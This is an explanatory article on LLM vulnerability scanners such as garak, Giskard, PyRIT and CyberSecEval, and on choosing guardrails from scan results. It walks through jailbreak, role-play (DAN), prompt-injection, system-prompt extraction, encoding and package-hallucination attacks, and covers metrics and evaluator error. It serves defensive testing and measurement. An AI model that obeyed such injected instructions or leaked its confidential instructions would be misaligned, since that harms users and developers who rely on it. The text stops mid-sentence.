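# LLM Vulnerability Scanners and Automatic Guardrail Selection

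## What scanners and guardrails do

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. Companies build customer-service assistants, search tools and coding tools on such models. An LLM vulnerability scanner tests a model, or an application built on one, for security faults. It sends many hostile prompts, judges the responses automatically and reports which attacks succeeded. A guardrail is a control outside the model's trained weights that instructs the model, checks its inputs or outputs, or limits its actions. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an account of IBM's guardrail system, compares the scanner to a penetration test, which is a simulated attack on a computer system, and the guardrail to a firewall. Scans are mostly occasional, whereas guardrails run on live traffic. In automatic guardrail selection, software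 uses a scan's results to choose or write the guardrail.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The developer of an application usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. For example, the developer of a garden shop's assistant might instruct it to answer questions about plants and orders, stay polite, and keep the code name of next spring's product line secret.

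A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. For example, an assistant that normally refuses to swear may do so when a customer asks it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. This is harmless, but the same technique might produce malware from a model capable of writing it.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. For example, the customer persuades the assistant to ignore the shop's rules and print its system prompt, which reveals the code name. AI セキュリティ分科会 (2025), an AI security subcommittee under Japan's communications ministry, also uses a leaked code name as its example. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in material that the application fetches. The subcommittee gives the example of a web page with a hidden instruction for any fact-checking AI to declare the page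 true. An innocent user who asks an assistant to check the page is then told that its false claims are true.

Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) classes both jailbreaks and direct injections as direct prompting attacks. For a defender, how an attack reaches the model matters more than what it is called, because a filter on the user's message doesn't check text hidden in a web page.

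All of these attacks work because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any fetched documents as one run of text. NIST traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and likens it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary web form. David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the comparison can undermine defences. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, but current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt.

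### One prompt through a scan

Scanners differ in detail but share a design. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as a suite of pairs, each made up of an attacker that supplies prompts and an evaluator that determines whether the prompts worked.

The garden shop's developer connects the scanner to the assistant. The assistant and any guardrails already around it are the target. The scanner then runs a probe, a set of prompts (or a procedure for producing them) designed to elicit one kind of failure, in this case disclosure of the system prompt. If the probe uses static attacks, the prompts come from a list that somebody wrote before the scan. If it uses model-written attacks, another language model writes them during the scan, perhaps using a description of the shop's rules. The scanner sends each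 prompt to the target and stores the answer.

The evaluator then checks the answer. Garak, an open-source scanner built around a library of known attacks, calls this component a detector. A simple evaluator searches the answer for a string, here the code name. A more elaborate one sends the answer, the attack and the shop's rules to another language model and asks for a verdict and sometimes an explanation. The report lists the failures.

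Both kinds of evaluator make mistakes. A string search counts a refusal as a leak if it repeats the code name, and misses an answer that describes the secret product without naming it. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) concede in *garak* that a detector of this type recognises a single known issue and does not generalise to others. An evaluator model handles paraphrase better, but it is itself a language model and can misjudge an answer.

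### Attack success rate and false block rate

Two fractions summarise how a defence performs:

- Attack success rate = attack attempts judged successful ÷ all attack attempts
- False block rate = legitimate requests wrongly refused ÷ all legitimate requests

Suppose the scanner sends the shop's assistant 200 hostile prompts and the evaluator marks 30 as successes, an attack success rate of 15%. The developer adds a guardrail, repeats the same 200 prompts and gets 6 successes, or 3%. She then sends 100 ordinary customer questions, and the guarded assistant refuses 8 of them, including one about killing slugs, which is a false block rate of 8%. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 400 of 5,000 genuine questions in a day.

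A guardrail that refused every request would let through 0% of attacks but also block 100% of harmless requests, so the attack success rate means little without the false block rate. Measuring the false block rate requires harmless requests that look suspicious. XSTest, one of the public test sets that DeLuca and colleagues list, has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse.

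The attack success rate also depends on whether each prompt or each goal counts as an attempt. If the 200 prompts were ten tries at each of 20 forbidden goals, and the 30 successes were spread across 12 of those goals, the success rate would be 15% per prompt and 60% per goal. Evaluator errors also change the measured rate. If the evaluator had missed ten real leaks and made no other mistakes, the true rate before the guardrail would have been 20% per prompt.

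### Where guardrails act

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, shows a message passing through input checks, then a dialogue stage that may fetch documents or run tools, then output checks. The other places to apply guardrails are the system prompt and the permissions of the surrounding software.

| Where the guardrail acts | What it has to work with | What escapes it |
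|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The model's own reading of the whole prompt | Whether the model obeyed |
| Input filter | The user's message, before the model runs | The eventual answer, and hostile text in documents that arrive later |
| Dialogue rules | The course of the conversation, sorted into foreseen kinds of request | Requests that fit no foreseen kind, or look like a harmless one |
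| Output filter | The finished answer, sometimes with the request | Actions that tools have already carried out |
| Limits on tools and permissions | The proposed action, its parameters and the account it runs under | Harmful text, and misuse of actions that the limits allow |

System instructions are easy to write, but the model receives them in the same stream as the attacker's text, and nothing guarantees that they will take priority. AI セキュリティ分科会 therefore advises developers to keep passwords and access keys out of the system prompt, so that a leak exposes less.

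An input filter can reject a message or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. The filter may be a blocklist of forbidden strings, a trained classifier, or a second language model that applies a written policy. According to the Japanese subcommittee's annex, a blocklist is simple and fast but can miss unknown patterns, while a second model can make mistakes and slows the application down. The annex therefore recommends using several methods together. To catch an indirect injection, the application must also run a similar check on the documents it fetches, which NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* calls a retrieval rail.

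Stacking defenses helps less when they fail on the same attacks. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it is vulnerable to 10%. If the failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks succeed, but if the filter and the model fail on the same prompts, up to 10% can. NIST raises the possibility of such correlated failures and adds that attackers can target the detection systems themselves.

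Dialogue rules govern what the assistant does at each turn, such as asking for an order number before discussing a delivery. In NeMo Guardrails, these rules operate on standardised descriptions of messages, which NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* calls canonical forms. Canonical forms make rules easy to write but discard detail. If an attack is labelled as a question about roses because it resembles one, the rules for rose questions apply to it.

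Limits on tools work without having to recognise an attack. If the shop's assistant reaches the order database through a read-only account, no prompt can make it delete an order through that account. A developer can also require the user's confirmation before a tool runs, or restrict the values the model may pass to it. Because current defences leave models open to injection, NIST suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

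### What "automatic selection" can mean

Once a scan has found weaknesses, software can respond by choosing an existing defence, writing a new check or retraining a filter.

Choosing among ready-made configurations is the least ambitious of these. For example, a developer may have three settings of one guardrail product. Software repeats the scan under each, sends the same ordinary questions, and keeps the setting with the lowest attack success rate among those whose false block rate the developer can tolerate. Brokman and colleagues note that garak's connection to NeMo Guardrails allows this kind of comparison between levels of defence. The procedure cannot add a protection that none of the settings offers. It also tends to overstate how well the chosen setting works, because the same prompts are used to choose it and to score it. A fairer estimate requires attacks held out from the selection.

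Generating guard rules goes a step further by turning a finding into a new check, which might be a text pattern, a classifier threshold or a sentence of written policy. Fujitsu's scanner and guardrails generate rules from scan results in this way. Deciding how broad a rule should be is difficult. If a scan finds that a pirate role-play made the assistant swear, a rule against the word "pirate" would let the next persona through, but a rule against all role-play would make the assistant refuse to help a parent plan a pirate party.

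Retraining a guard classifier changes the filter's internal weights but not the written rules. The classifier is a small model that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. Developers add the observed attacks to its training examples, preferably with harmless requests that resemble them, and train it again. (IBM's OneShield similarly updates its detectors periodically with data from live use and a little human supervision, though that data need not consist of attacks.) A retrained classifier may catch wordings that no one thought to write a rule for. However, developers can't read its new decision boundary as they could a written rule, and it may block harmless requests that it previously allowed, so they need to measure the false block rate again after every update.

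### Variants, new techniques and adaptive attackers

Attacks that were absent from the scan can be variants of known techniques or new techniques. A variant is a new wording or instance of a technique that the defender has already seen, such as role-play with a drill sergeant instead of the pirate. A new technique works in a way that neither the scan nor the guardrail's training data represented. If a shop's scan contained only role-play, a new technique could be a request in an unusual encoding or in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. According to NIST, such attacks can work because the model can understand the input even though its safety training didn't cover it.

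Whether an attack is new depends partly on the defender. Researchers have long known about encoding attacks, but these may still be new to the garden shop's filter. It also depends on how broadly one defines a technique, and people will disagree about whether a bedtime story with a swearing pirate is more role-play or something else. A test on "unseen" attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its designers chose them. Prompts withheld at random from one list are mostly variants of those that remain, so testing against new techniques requires withholding whole families of attacks.

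An adaptive attacker is a person or program that observes the defence and changes the attack in response. NIST describes automated attacks that combine an attacker model, a target and a judge to refine prompts without human help. These attacks require only the ability to send queries.

Success against variants shows that the defence has captured something the variants share, such as the request to adopt a persona. A new technique may lack that feature, in which case the earlier success is no evidence that the defence will block it. Passing a test on new techniques is stronger evidence, but the test is still a fixed sample of prompts, usually written without regard to this particular defence. It measures an average, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the worst case and can discard every failure. If each attempt against the guarded shop assistant had an independent 3% chance of success,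 equal to its attack success rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a blocked trick may keep failing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 100 attempts.

For this reason NIST holds that a defence's effectiveness depends on how it handles unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that those who propose a defence should also try to break it. It observes that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen type of attack. The shop's read-only database account prevents the assistant from deleting orders whether the attack is known or new, though it does not stop the assistant from revealing one customer's order to another.

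## garak: testing with a library of known attacks

Garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, is a free, open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. When Derczynski and colleagues introduced garak in 2024, testers had no common tool for trying published attacks on language models, so they had to adapt researchers' code or pick up techniques from Twitter and Discord. Garak collects such attacks in one library and lets a tester run them against almost any system that takes text and returns text.

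### The parts of a scan

A generator connects garak to the target. It sends a prompt, returns the reply, and handles tasks such as logging in and waiting when the service is busy. Garak includes generators for OpenAI, Hugging Face and several other providers, and a general-purpose one for web services. The developer of the garden shop's assistant could connect garak to the bare model or to the finished application, but only scanning the finished application tests her system prompt and filters.

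Probes supply the attacks. The 2024 library included 666 jailbreak prompts from online communities, requests for malware, instructions encoded in Morse code or Base64, and tests of whether a model would reproduce passages from its training data. It also included some automated procedures, such as the published methods GCG and AutoDAN, which search for text that can jailbreak a particular model. Because these searches take time, garak also offers cached results from earlier searches.

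A buff changes the prompts before the generator sends them. It might paraphrase them, put them in lowercase, encode them, or translate them into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, a way of testing software with many altered inputs. Buffs are an easy way to produce variants, but they need an existing attack to start from.

A detector gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a hit. The harness runs these parts in order. By default, according to garak's documentation, it takes one probe at a time and runs that probe's listed detectors on the replies. A last component converts the scores into passes and failures. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls this component an evaluator, although the detectors do the judging.

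### The comparison with Nmap

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. An older copy of the project's home page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, describes garak as "nmap for LLMs". The newer version more cautiously says that garak does "somewhat similar things" to Nmap and to Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks on conventional software.

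Nmap can try every port on a computer because ports are numbered within a fixed range, but garak can't try every possible prompt. Derczynski and colleagues accept that the full set of vulnerabilities is unknowable even for a single model. A model's replies to the same prompt also vary, so a garak scan can send each prompt several times.

Faults are also harder to define in a language model than in a network. Nmap can establish that a port is open, even though the network's owner must decide whether that is a problem. Garak's detectors often have to classify text by its meaning, and the right classification depends on what the owner allows. A limerick insulting the manager is a failure for the garden shop's assistant but might be the intended output of a comedy app. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failure modes, so getting hostile text out of it "may be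 bad form, but it is not a security issue".

### Package hallucination from start to finish

Programmers import packages, which are code that others have published in public repositories such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of these errors across several programming languages and models, gives the example of an invented package called securehashlib. An attacker who notices that models recommend it can register the name and publish a package that appears to hash passwords but secretly sends them elsewhere. Developers who follow the recommendation then install the attacker's package. Bar Lanyado demonstrated the scheme with ChatGPT in a 2023 blog post, and garak's package hallucination probe is based on his account.

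The Python version of the probe asks the target to write Python code. Suppose one prompt asks for a program that stores passwords safely. The generator sends the prompt ten times and returns ten programs. The probe's main detector is a PyPI detector, so the harness passes the programs to it. The detector checks the packages each program imports against a list of the modules that come with Python and an archived list of the packages on PyPI. A program that imports a package on neither list, such as securehashlib, is a hit. If three of the ten programs are hits, the attack success rate for this prompt is 30%.

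An ordinary developer could have typed the prompt in this test, and that developer would be the victim. Because the prompt is not hostile, an input filter has nothing to catch. A more useful guardrail would check the imports in the model's output, much as the detector does.

The detector's accuracy depends on the age of its lists. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues described a detector that looked packages up in the repositories during the scan. garak now uses dated copies, and the default copy for Python is from October 2024 (the introduction to the documentation page still names a list from December 2021). The detector would therefore count a genuine Python package that first appeared in 2025 as a hallucination. Missing a malicious package is more worrying. If an attacker registered securehashlib before October 2024, the name is on the list, and the detector passes a program that imports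 the attacker's code.

### Keyword detectors and classifiers

The package detector can compare a reply with an outside record. Most failures have no such record, so garak detects them with keywords or trained classifiers.

DAN, short for "do anything now", is a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without restrictions. Garak's keyword detector for these attacks searches the reply for phrases such as "Developer Mode", which a model tends to print when it adopts the character. Like any string search, the detector can miss a reply that complies without using such a phrase, or flag one that uses the phrase but gives no forbidden help.

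The choice of keywords can decide the result. garak's *Reading the results* describes a 2023 sample run in which a profanity probe collected 20 replies from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A detector with a list of insulting animal references flagged none, so GPT-2 passed on all 20. A detector with a list of insults about mental disability flagged three of the same replies, a failure rate of 15%.

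A trained classifier can recognise an insult that is missing from a keyword list, though its criteria are harder to inspect. Derczynski and colleagues added classifiers to garak because keyword detectors, like the signatures in antivirus software, do not generalise beyond known failures. They caution that model outputs vary so much that measuring a detector precisely may require people to label replies from each new model. The maintainers now test some detectors against labelled replies, but others have no scores from such tests, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*.

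### The attack generator

Most of garak's probes in 2024 sent their prompts in a set order, whatever the target replied. The attack-generation module, atkgen, holds a conversation with the target instead. Its attacker is a copy of GPT-2 that Derczynski and colleagues trained on Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke an AI assistant.

They ran a toxicity classifier over these conversations and kept the ones in which the assistant eventually produced a toxic reply. They split each conversation into pairs of an assistant message and the person's next message, leaving out the toxic reply. GPT-2 learned to write the person's messages from these pairs. During a scan, it receives the target's latest reply and writes a message of the kind that preceded toxic replies in the records. The conversation continues for up to five turns on each side. Because GPT-2 receives only the latest reply,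 it cannot build up an attack over several turns or detect that an approach has already failed.

Derczynski and colleagues tried it on seven models, and it elicited toxic text from all of them. The rates ranged from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta, with GPT-4 at 2.9%. The samples were small. The paper reports ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in another, which makes at most 100 replies per model, so the GPT-3.5 result could rest on a single reply. The rates also reflect more than a model's safety training. Wizard uncensored, which was trained without the usual refusals, had a rate of 5.7%, well below GPT-2's 17.0%. A test of Cohere's models could not be completed because the company's interface rejected the attacker's messages as too toxic.

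The same toxicity classifier selected the training conversations and scored the results, so the attacker learned to elicit whatever this classifier labels toxic, including text it labels wrongly. Derczynski and colleagues describe the classifier's quality as unknown. Another weakness is that developers have trained models specifically to resist the provocations in Anthropic's widely used data. To address this, garak records its own successful attacks, which users can add to the training data. This keeps the attacker more current, but it learns only from attacks that garak's detectors flagged.

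### The report, the hit log and the headline score

A scan produces a full record of prompts, replies and detector scores, a web page that summarises them, and a hit log containing only the successful attempts. Derczynski and colleagues show extracts from a scan of GPT-3.5 Turbo that logged 11,426 hits. In one extract, the model denies that 7,253 is a prime number and offers 19 and 383 as factors, although their product is 7,277. An error like this poses little security risk to a garden shop, so someone has to read the log before deciding which hits need a guardrail.

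Each probe has tags for lists such as the OWASP list of security risks, so the summary page can group probes in several ways, including by OWASP category. A probe can have more than one tag. For example, package hallucination falls under LLM02 (insecure output handling in the 2023 edition) and LLM09 (overreliance on a model's answers in the same edition).

Suppose a scan contains only three probes, and the target passes 40% of the package hallucination tests, 90% of the false-claim tests and 80% of the role-play jailbreak tests. Suppose also that the false-claim probe is tagged LLM09 and the jailbreak probe is tagged LLM01 (prompt injection).

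| Grouping | Heading | Probes included | Average pass rate | Lowest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By probe | Package hallucination | Package hallucination | 40% | 40% |
| By probe | False claims | False claims | 90% | 90% |
| By probe | Role-play jailbreaks | Role-play jailbreaks | 80% | 80% |
| By OWASP category | LLM01 | Role-play jailbreaks | 80% | 80% |
| By OWASP category | LLM02 | Package hallucination | 40% | 40% |
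| By OWASP category | LLM09 | Package hallucination, false claims | 65% | 40% |

If the developer averages the three headings, her assistant scores 70% grouped by probe and about 62% grouped by OWASP category. If she counts headings with an average below 70%, one of three fails in the first grouping and two of three in the second. The assistant's answers are the same in both groupings, but the package hallucination results count twice under OWASP's categories. Derczynski and colleagues therefore advise users to pick a grouping that suits the target's context.

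Averaging also partly hides the weak result under LLM09. According to garak's *Reporting*, the tool now avoids this by converting results into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and giving each group the lowest grade in it.

### How the scoring has changed

The maintainers have also changed how garak counts repeated attempts. An attack success rate of 20% conceals the difference between one prompt in five that always works and five prompts that each work one time in five. Garak now reports a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* replies to a prompt is a hit. For a prompt with *n* replies, of which *c* are hits:

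hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. Garak averages the result over all prompts. If each prompt gets five replies and exactly one of the five is a hit, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. If one prompt in five always works and the others never do, all three figures are 20%.

Garak also compares each pass rate with those of recently tested models. It subtracts their average pass rate from the target's and divides by their standard deviation to get a Z-score. Suppose the reference models pass a test 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A target that passes 35% of the time has a Z-score of +1.5, well above average, even though 65% of the attacks still succeed. Garak's *Calibration* warns that a high Z-score can accompany a low pass rate, so garak grades the two separately and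 uses the lower grade.

garak can combine these grades into a single score. The maintainers sort probes into tiers by importance, and garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes the calculation. garak takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the top two tiers and gives Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2 in the final score. Low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply. For example, Tier 1 grades of 5, 5 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 2.1, whereas their ordinary average is 3.7. If every Tier 2 grade is 4, the final score is 2.8.

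The maintainers say that relying on this number instead of the full report is a security risk. They also expect an unchanged target to score worse with newer versions of garak, and advise comparing scores only between scans that use the same version and configuration. A developer who scans her assistant, adds a guardrail, updates garak and scans again cannot tell how much of the change in score came from the guardrail.

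### Garak in 2026

Rubinlake's third-party profile, *Garak Evaluar*, lists garak 0.17.0, from September 2026, as the latest release, after 0.15.0 in May and 0.16.0 in August. NVIDIA offers early access to NeMo Auditor, which runs garak's probes and detectors.

The library has grown since 2024. The package hallucination probe originally covered only Python and now also covers JavaScript, Ruby, Rust, Dart, Perl and Raku. Newer probe families try to make the target produce code that exploits the software around it, or control codes that can manipulate a terminal window. Another family inspects the model's files. The release notes for version 0.12.0 list new audio probes and the removal of the generator for Octo, a model-hosting service (garak, 2025). According to the tool directory AppSec Santa, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates and a generator for live connections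 over WebSocket. Old probes can stay in the library, since its lowest tier includes duplicated and deprecated ones.

The tiers also reflect a narrower idea of security. In explaining the tiers, garak's maintainers write that making a model say rude things is a content safety issue that can damage a company's reputation, but is not a security issue. They generally put role-play jailbreaks in Tier 1, malware requests in Tier 2 and encoding attacks in Tier 3.

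A more ambitious change separates the technique of an attack from its intent, the behaviour it is supposed to elicit. In the 2024 design, each probe combined the two. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes probes that apply one technique, such as role-play, to many intents, such as hate speech or giving out software product keys. The maintainers also plan to record how the target behaves without any attack, because role-play has not bypassed a safeguard if the assistant gives out product keys when simply asked.

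This could be the most useful addition for choosing guardrails. If role-play succeeds with every intent, the developer might strengthen the input filter against role-play. If product keys leak under every technique, an output filter for product keys makes more sense. But as of July 2026, the maintainers describe the feature as experimental and incomplete.

The basic design of garak limits its support for agents, which are applications where the model takes actions through tools. The documentation still describes the target as something that takes prompts and returns text. A tester can connect garak to an agent and examine its replies, but if the shop's assistant cancels a customer's order and then replies with a polite greeting, a detector that reads only the greeting finds nothing wrong. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues excluded problems such as insufficient access controls from garak's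 scope and recommended using it alongside other security tools.

### What a clean report establishes

A clean report means that, on the day of the scan, the chosen detectors found no failures in the target's replies to the chosen prompts. It suggests that someone who copies one of these attacks from the internet will probably fail against the same version of the target. It also gives the developer a baseline for later scans.

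Even this conclusion is weaker when there are fewer replies. If 20 independent replies contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 replies, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Garak's confidence intervals can be misleading here because garak computes them by repeatedly resampling the observed results, and resampling a list of passes produces only passes. Unless garak has error rates for the detector, it treats the detector as perfect, so the interval around a clean result has zero width.

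A larger sample would not reveal attacks missing from the library or correct a detector that looks for the wrong words. Because the library is public, developers can also train models and filters on its prompts. Derczynski and colleagues expect scores on any fixed set of prompts to rise as developers fix the particular problems it exposes, while the set becomes less representative of real attacks. A guardrail could therefore pass garak's tests by recognising the library's prompts and still let a new technique through.

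garak's developers rejected a percentage scale for the overall score because 100% would suggest a fully secure target, which garak can never demonstrate. A clean report also can't show that a guarded assistant is still useful to customers, so the assistant's developer has to measure the false block rate separately.

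## Four scanners compared: how attacks are written and how success is judged

Garak takes most of its attacks from a library and judges many of the replies by matching keywords. Other scanners write attacks for the application being tested, or use a second language model to judge the replies. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues compared four open-source scanners: garak, Giskard (from the company of the same name), Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran all four against the same models, then checked a sample of the verdicts by hand.

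All nine authors worked for Fujitsu, which sells its own scanner, so it gains if free ones look unreliable. One of them, Vainshtein (2025), later presented the comparison at an OWASP conference alongside Fujitsu's framework for scanning and guardrails. The team did publish its hand-labelled responses, so anyone can check the labels. It chose the four scanners from 15 candidates for their test quality, frequent updates and active communities, and acknowledged that another team might have chosen differently.

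### Giskard: requirements written for one application

A Giskard scan starts with the developer's description of the application. The garden shop's developer might write that her assistant answers questions about plants and orders and must not discuss unreleased products.

For tests such as information disclosure and harmful content, Giskard then calls a language model three times. The first call turns the description into requirements that a well-behaved assistant should meet, such as never revealing the name of a future product line. The second call writes prompts that might make the assistant break a requirement. After the assistant replies, the third call compares the reply with the requirement and gives a verdict with a reason.

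This lets Giskard test for failures that a public library such as garak's could not cover, like a leak of the shop's code name. But the attack and the verdict both depend on the first call. If the model omits the requirement to keep future products secret, Giskard neither attacks that weakness nor detects a leak.

Giskard also has static tests. One sends known prompt injections, and another adds control characters, such as backspaces, to an ordinary input and checks whether the answer changes significantly. In 2024, the model-written tests worked only with OpenAI's GPT models. Giskard's report listed only the attacks that its evaluator marked as successful, so Brokman and colleagues had to modify the code to see the rest. Without that change, a developer can use the report to find false alarms, but not successful attacks that the evaluator missed.

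### PyRIT: an attacker and an evaluator in a loop

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, leaves more of the work to the tester, who writes the instructions for both the attacker model and the evaluator model. In a single-turn attack, the attacker writes one prompt and the evaluator scores the reply. A multi-turn attack repeats these steps:

1. The attacker model writes a message intended to bring the conversation closer to a goal, such as disclosure of the shop's code name.
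2. The target replies.
3. The evaluator checks whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it does, PyRIT stops and records a success. Otherwise, the attacker writes another message.

An attacker of this kind can approach a forbidden subject gradually, which garak's GPT-2 attacker cannot do. The loop also makes evaluator errors more damaging, because a false alarm ends the conversation before the attack has worked, and a miss makes the attacker continue after it has already succeeded.

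The evaluator can return true or false, a rating from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1. Another option uses one model to assess another model's score. Brokman and colleagues found that changing the evaluator's instructions could significantly affect its performance, even when the instructions were well written. Two teams that scan with PyRIT may therefore be using quite different evaluators.

### CyberSecEval: checking code with fixed rules

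CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure code. Its prompts come from a collection of insecure code snippets covering 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. In the autocomplete test, the model continues from the ten lines that came before an insecure passage. In the instruct test, it receives a plain-language request for code that does the same job. As with garak's package hallucination probe, these are prompts an ordinary programmer might type.

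The evaluator, the Insecure Code Detector, uses static analysis, which inspects the code without running it. Some of its rules are simple text patterns, and others use Weggli and Semgrep, which search code by its structure. For example, one rule for C flags a standard function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available, which can overwrite neighbouring memory.

A static rule always produces the same result for the same code, and developers can read the rule. However, it may flag a harmless use of the copying function when the program has already checked the length. CyberSecEval also includes requests for malicious code and a set of prompt injections.

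### The 2024 results

Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 prompts against four models: Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sorted the attacks into broad types to compare the scanners. One type, "context and continuation", is a mixed group that includes prompts inviting a model to continue a prejudiced text and, in Giskard's case, tests for harmful content and information disclosure.

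They then labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and compared the labels with the scanners' verdicts. The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the four models. The last column is what the paper calls the margin of error.

| Scanner | Attack type | Prompts | Reported attack success rate | "Margin of error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
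| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak, single-turn | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
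| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

These scores come from old versions of the scanners and models that have since been replaced, but they still show how much a result depends on the scanner. The jailbreak success rate for Llama 3 8B was 7% with PyRIT, 10% with Giskard, 39% with garak and 45% with CyberSecEval. The scanners used different prompts, forbidden goals and evaluators, so a higher rate may mean that a scanner has stronger attacks, easier goals or an evaluator that flags too much.

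PyRIT's multi-turn attacks had higher success rates than its single-turn attacks on three of the four models. On GPT-4o, for example, the success rate was 45% for multi-turn attacks and 9% for single-turn attacks. On Mistral Small, single-turn attacks had the higher rate, at 30% compared with 19%. The comparison is suggestive at best because it used only 20 multi-turn prompts.

### What the error figures measure

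Brokman and colleagues use "margin of error" to mean how unreliable an evaluator's verdicts are when compared with human labels, not sampling uncertainty as in an opinion poll. They give no formula, but the term most naturally means the share of labelled responses that the evaluator misjudged. The highest value, 26.4%, is for garak's context-and-continuation attacks on Command R, so the evaluator was wrong about roughly one response in four.

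The paper draws these values as error bars around the attack success rates, which can mislead readers. The reported success rate for those attacks on Command R was 23%, so subtracting 26.4 points would give a negative rate. The values also don't distinguish missed successes from false alarms, so they can't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than 23%.

The labels cover only part of each category. For garak's context-and-continuation attacks, they came from 90 prompts in two probes, Goodside and Misleading, and the evaluator may have done better or worse on the rest. Some of the smallest values in the table can't be right as printed. The team labelled 45 multi-turn conversations for PyRIT, so a single mistake would produce an error rate of at least 2.2%, yet the table gives 0.1% and 0.2% for two models. These may be unconverted fractions, with 0.1 meaning 10%.

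The other headline figure is that scanners misclassified up to 37% of successful attacks as failures. If the garden shop's assistant leaked its code name 100 times, an evaluator with that miss rate would record 63 leaks. The figure is the worst result for any specific attack, so it isn't typical of the scanners, and it doesn't count false alarms.

Brokman and colleagues labelled only responses with a clear outcome. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but evaluators probably make more mistakes on the ambiguous responses that the study left out.

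### Two misjudged responses

In the first example, a static evaluator in Giskard missed a successful role-play jailbreak. The prompt asked the target to become a character without moral standards, and the target accepted the role and said it was willing to produce unethical content. The evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, because it often appears in models' refusals, so it recorded the attack as a failure.

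The second is a false alarm from Giskard's model-written tests. The attack was a request for help breaking into a school's computer system, which the target refused. Giskard's first model call had generated a requirement that the assistant give users a way to report problems, even though, according to its description, the application worked without any outside mechanisms. The evaluator found no reporting mechanism in the refusal and recorded a vulnerability.

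Software that chose guardrails based on these two verdicts would miss a successful jailbreak and try to fix a correct refusal.

### How evaluator error changes a scan

Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attacks to the garden shop's assistant, and 100 of them succeed. The evaluator catches 70 of the successes and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 failures as successes.

| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator passes | Total |
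|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The scanner reports an attack success rate of 16%, although the true rate is 10%. The evaluator is wrong about only 10% of the failed attacks, but there are nine times as many failures as successes, so most of the attacks it counts as successful actually failed.

The evaluator's recall, the share of real successes that it catches, is 70%. Its precision, the share of flagged attacks that really succeeded, is 70 ÷ 160, or about 44%. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which is lower than the 90% an evaluator would score on this scan if it never flagged anything.

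The general relationship, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation, is:

R = T × S + F × (1 − S)

Here R is the reported attack success rate and S is the true one. T is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator catches, and F is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. In the example, R = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16. If both T and F are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

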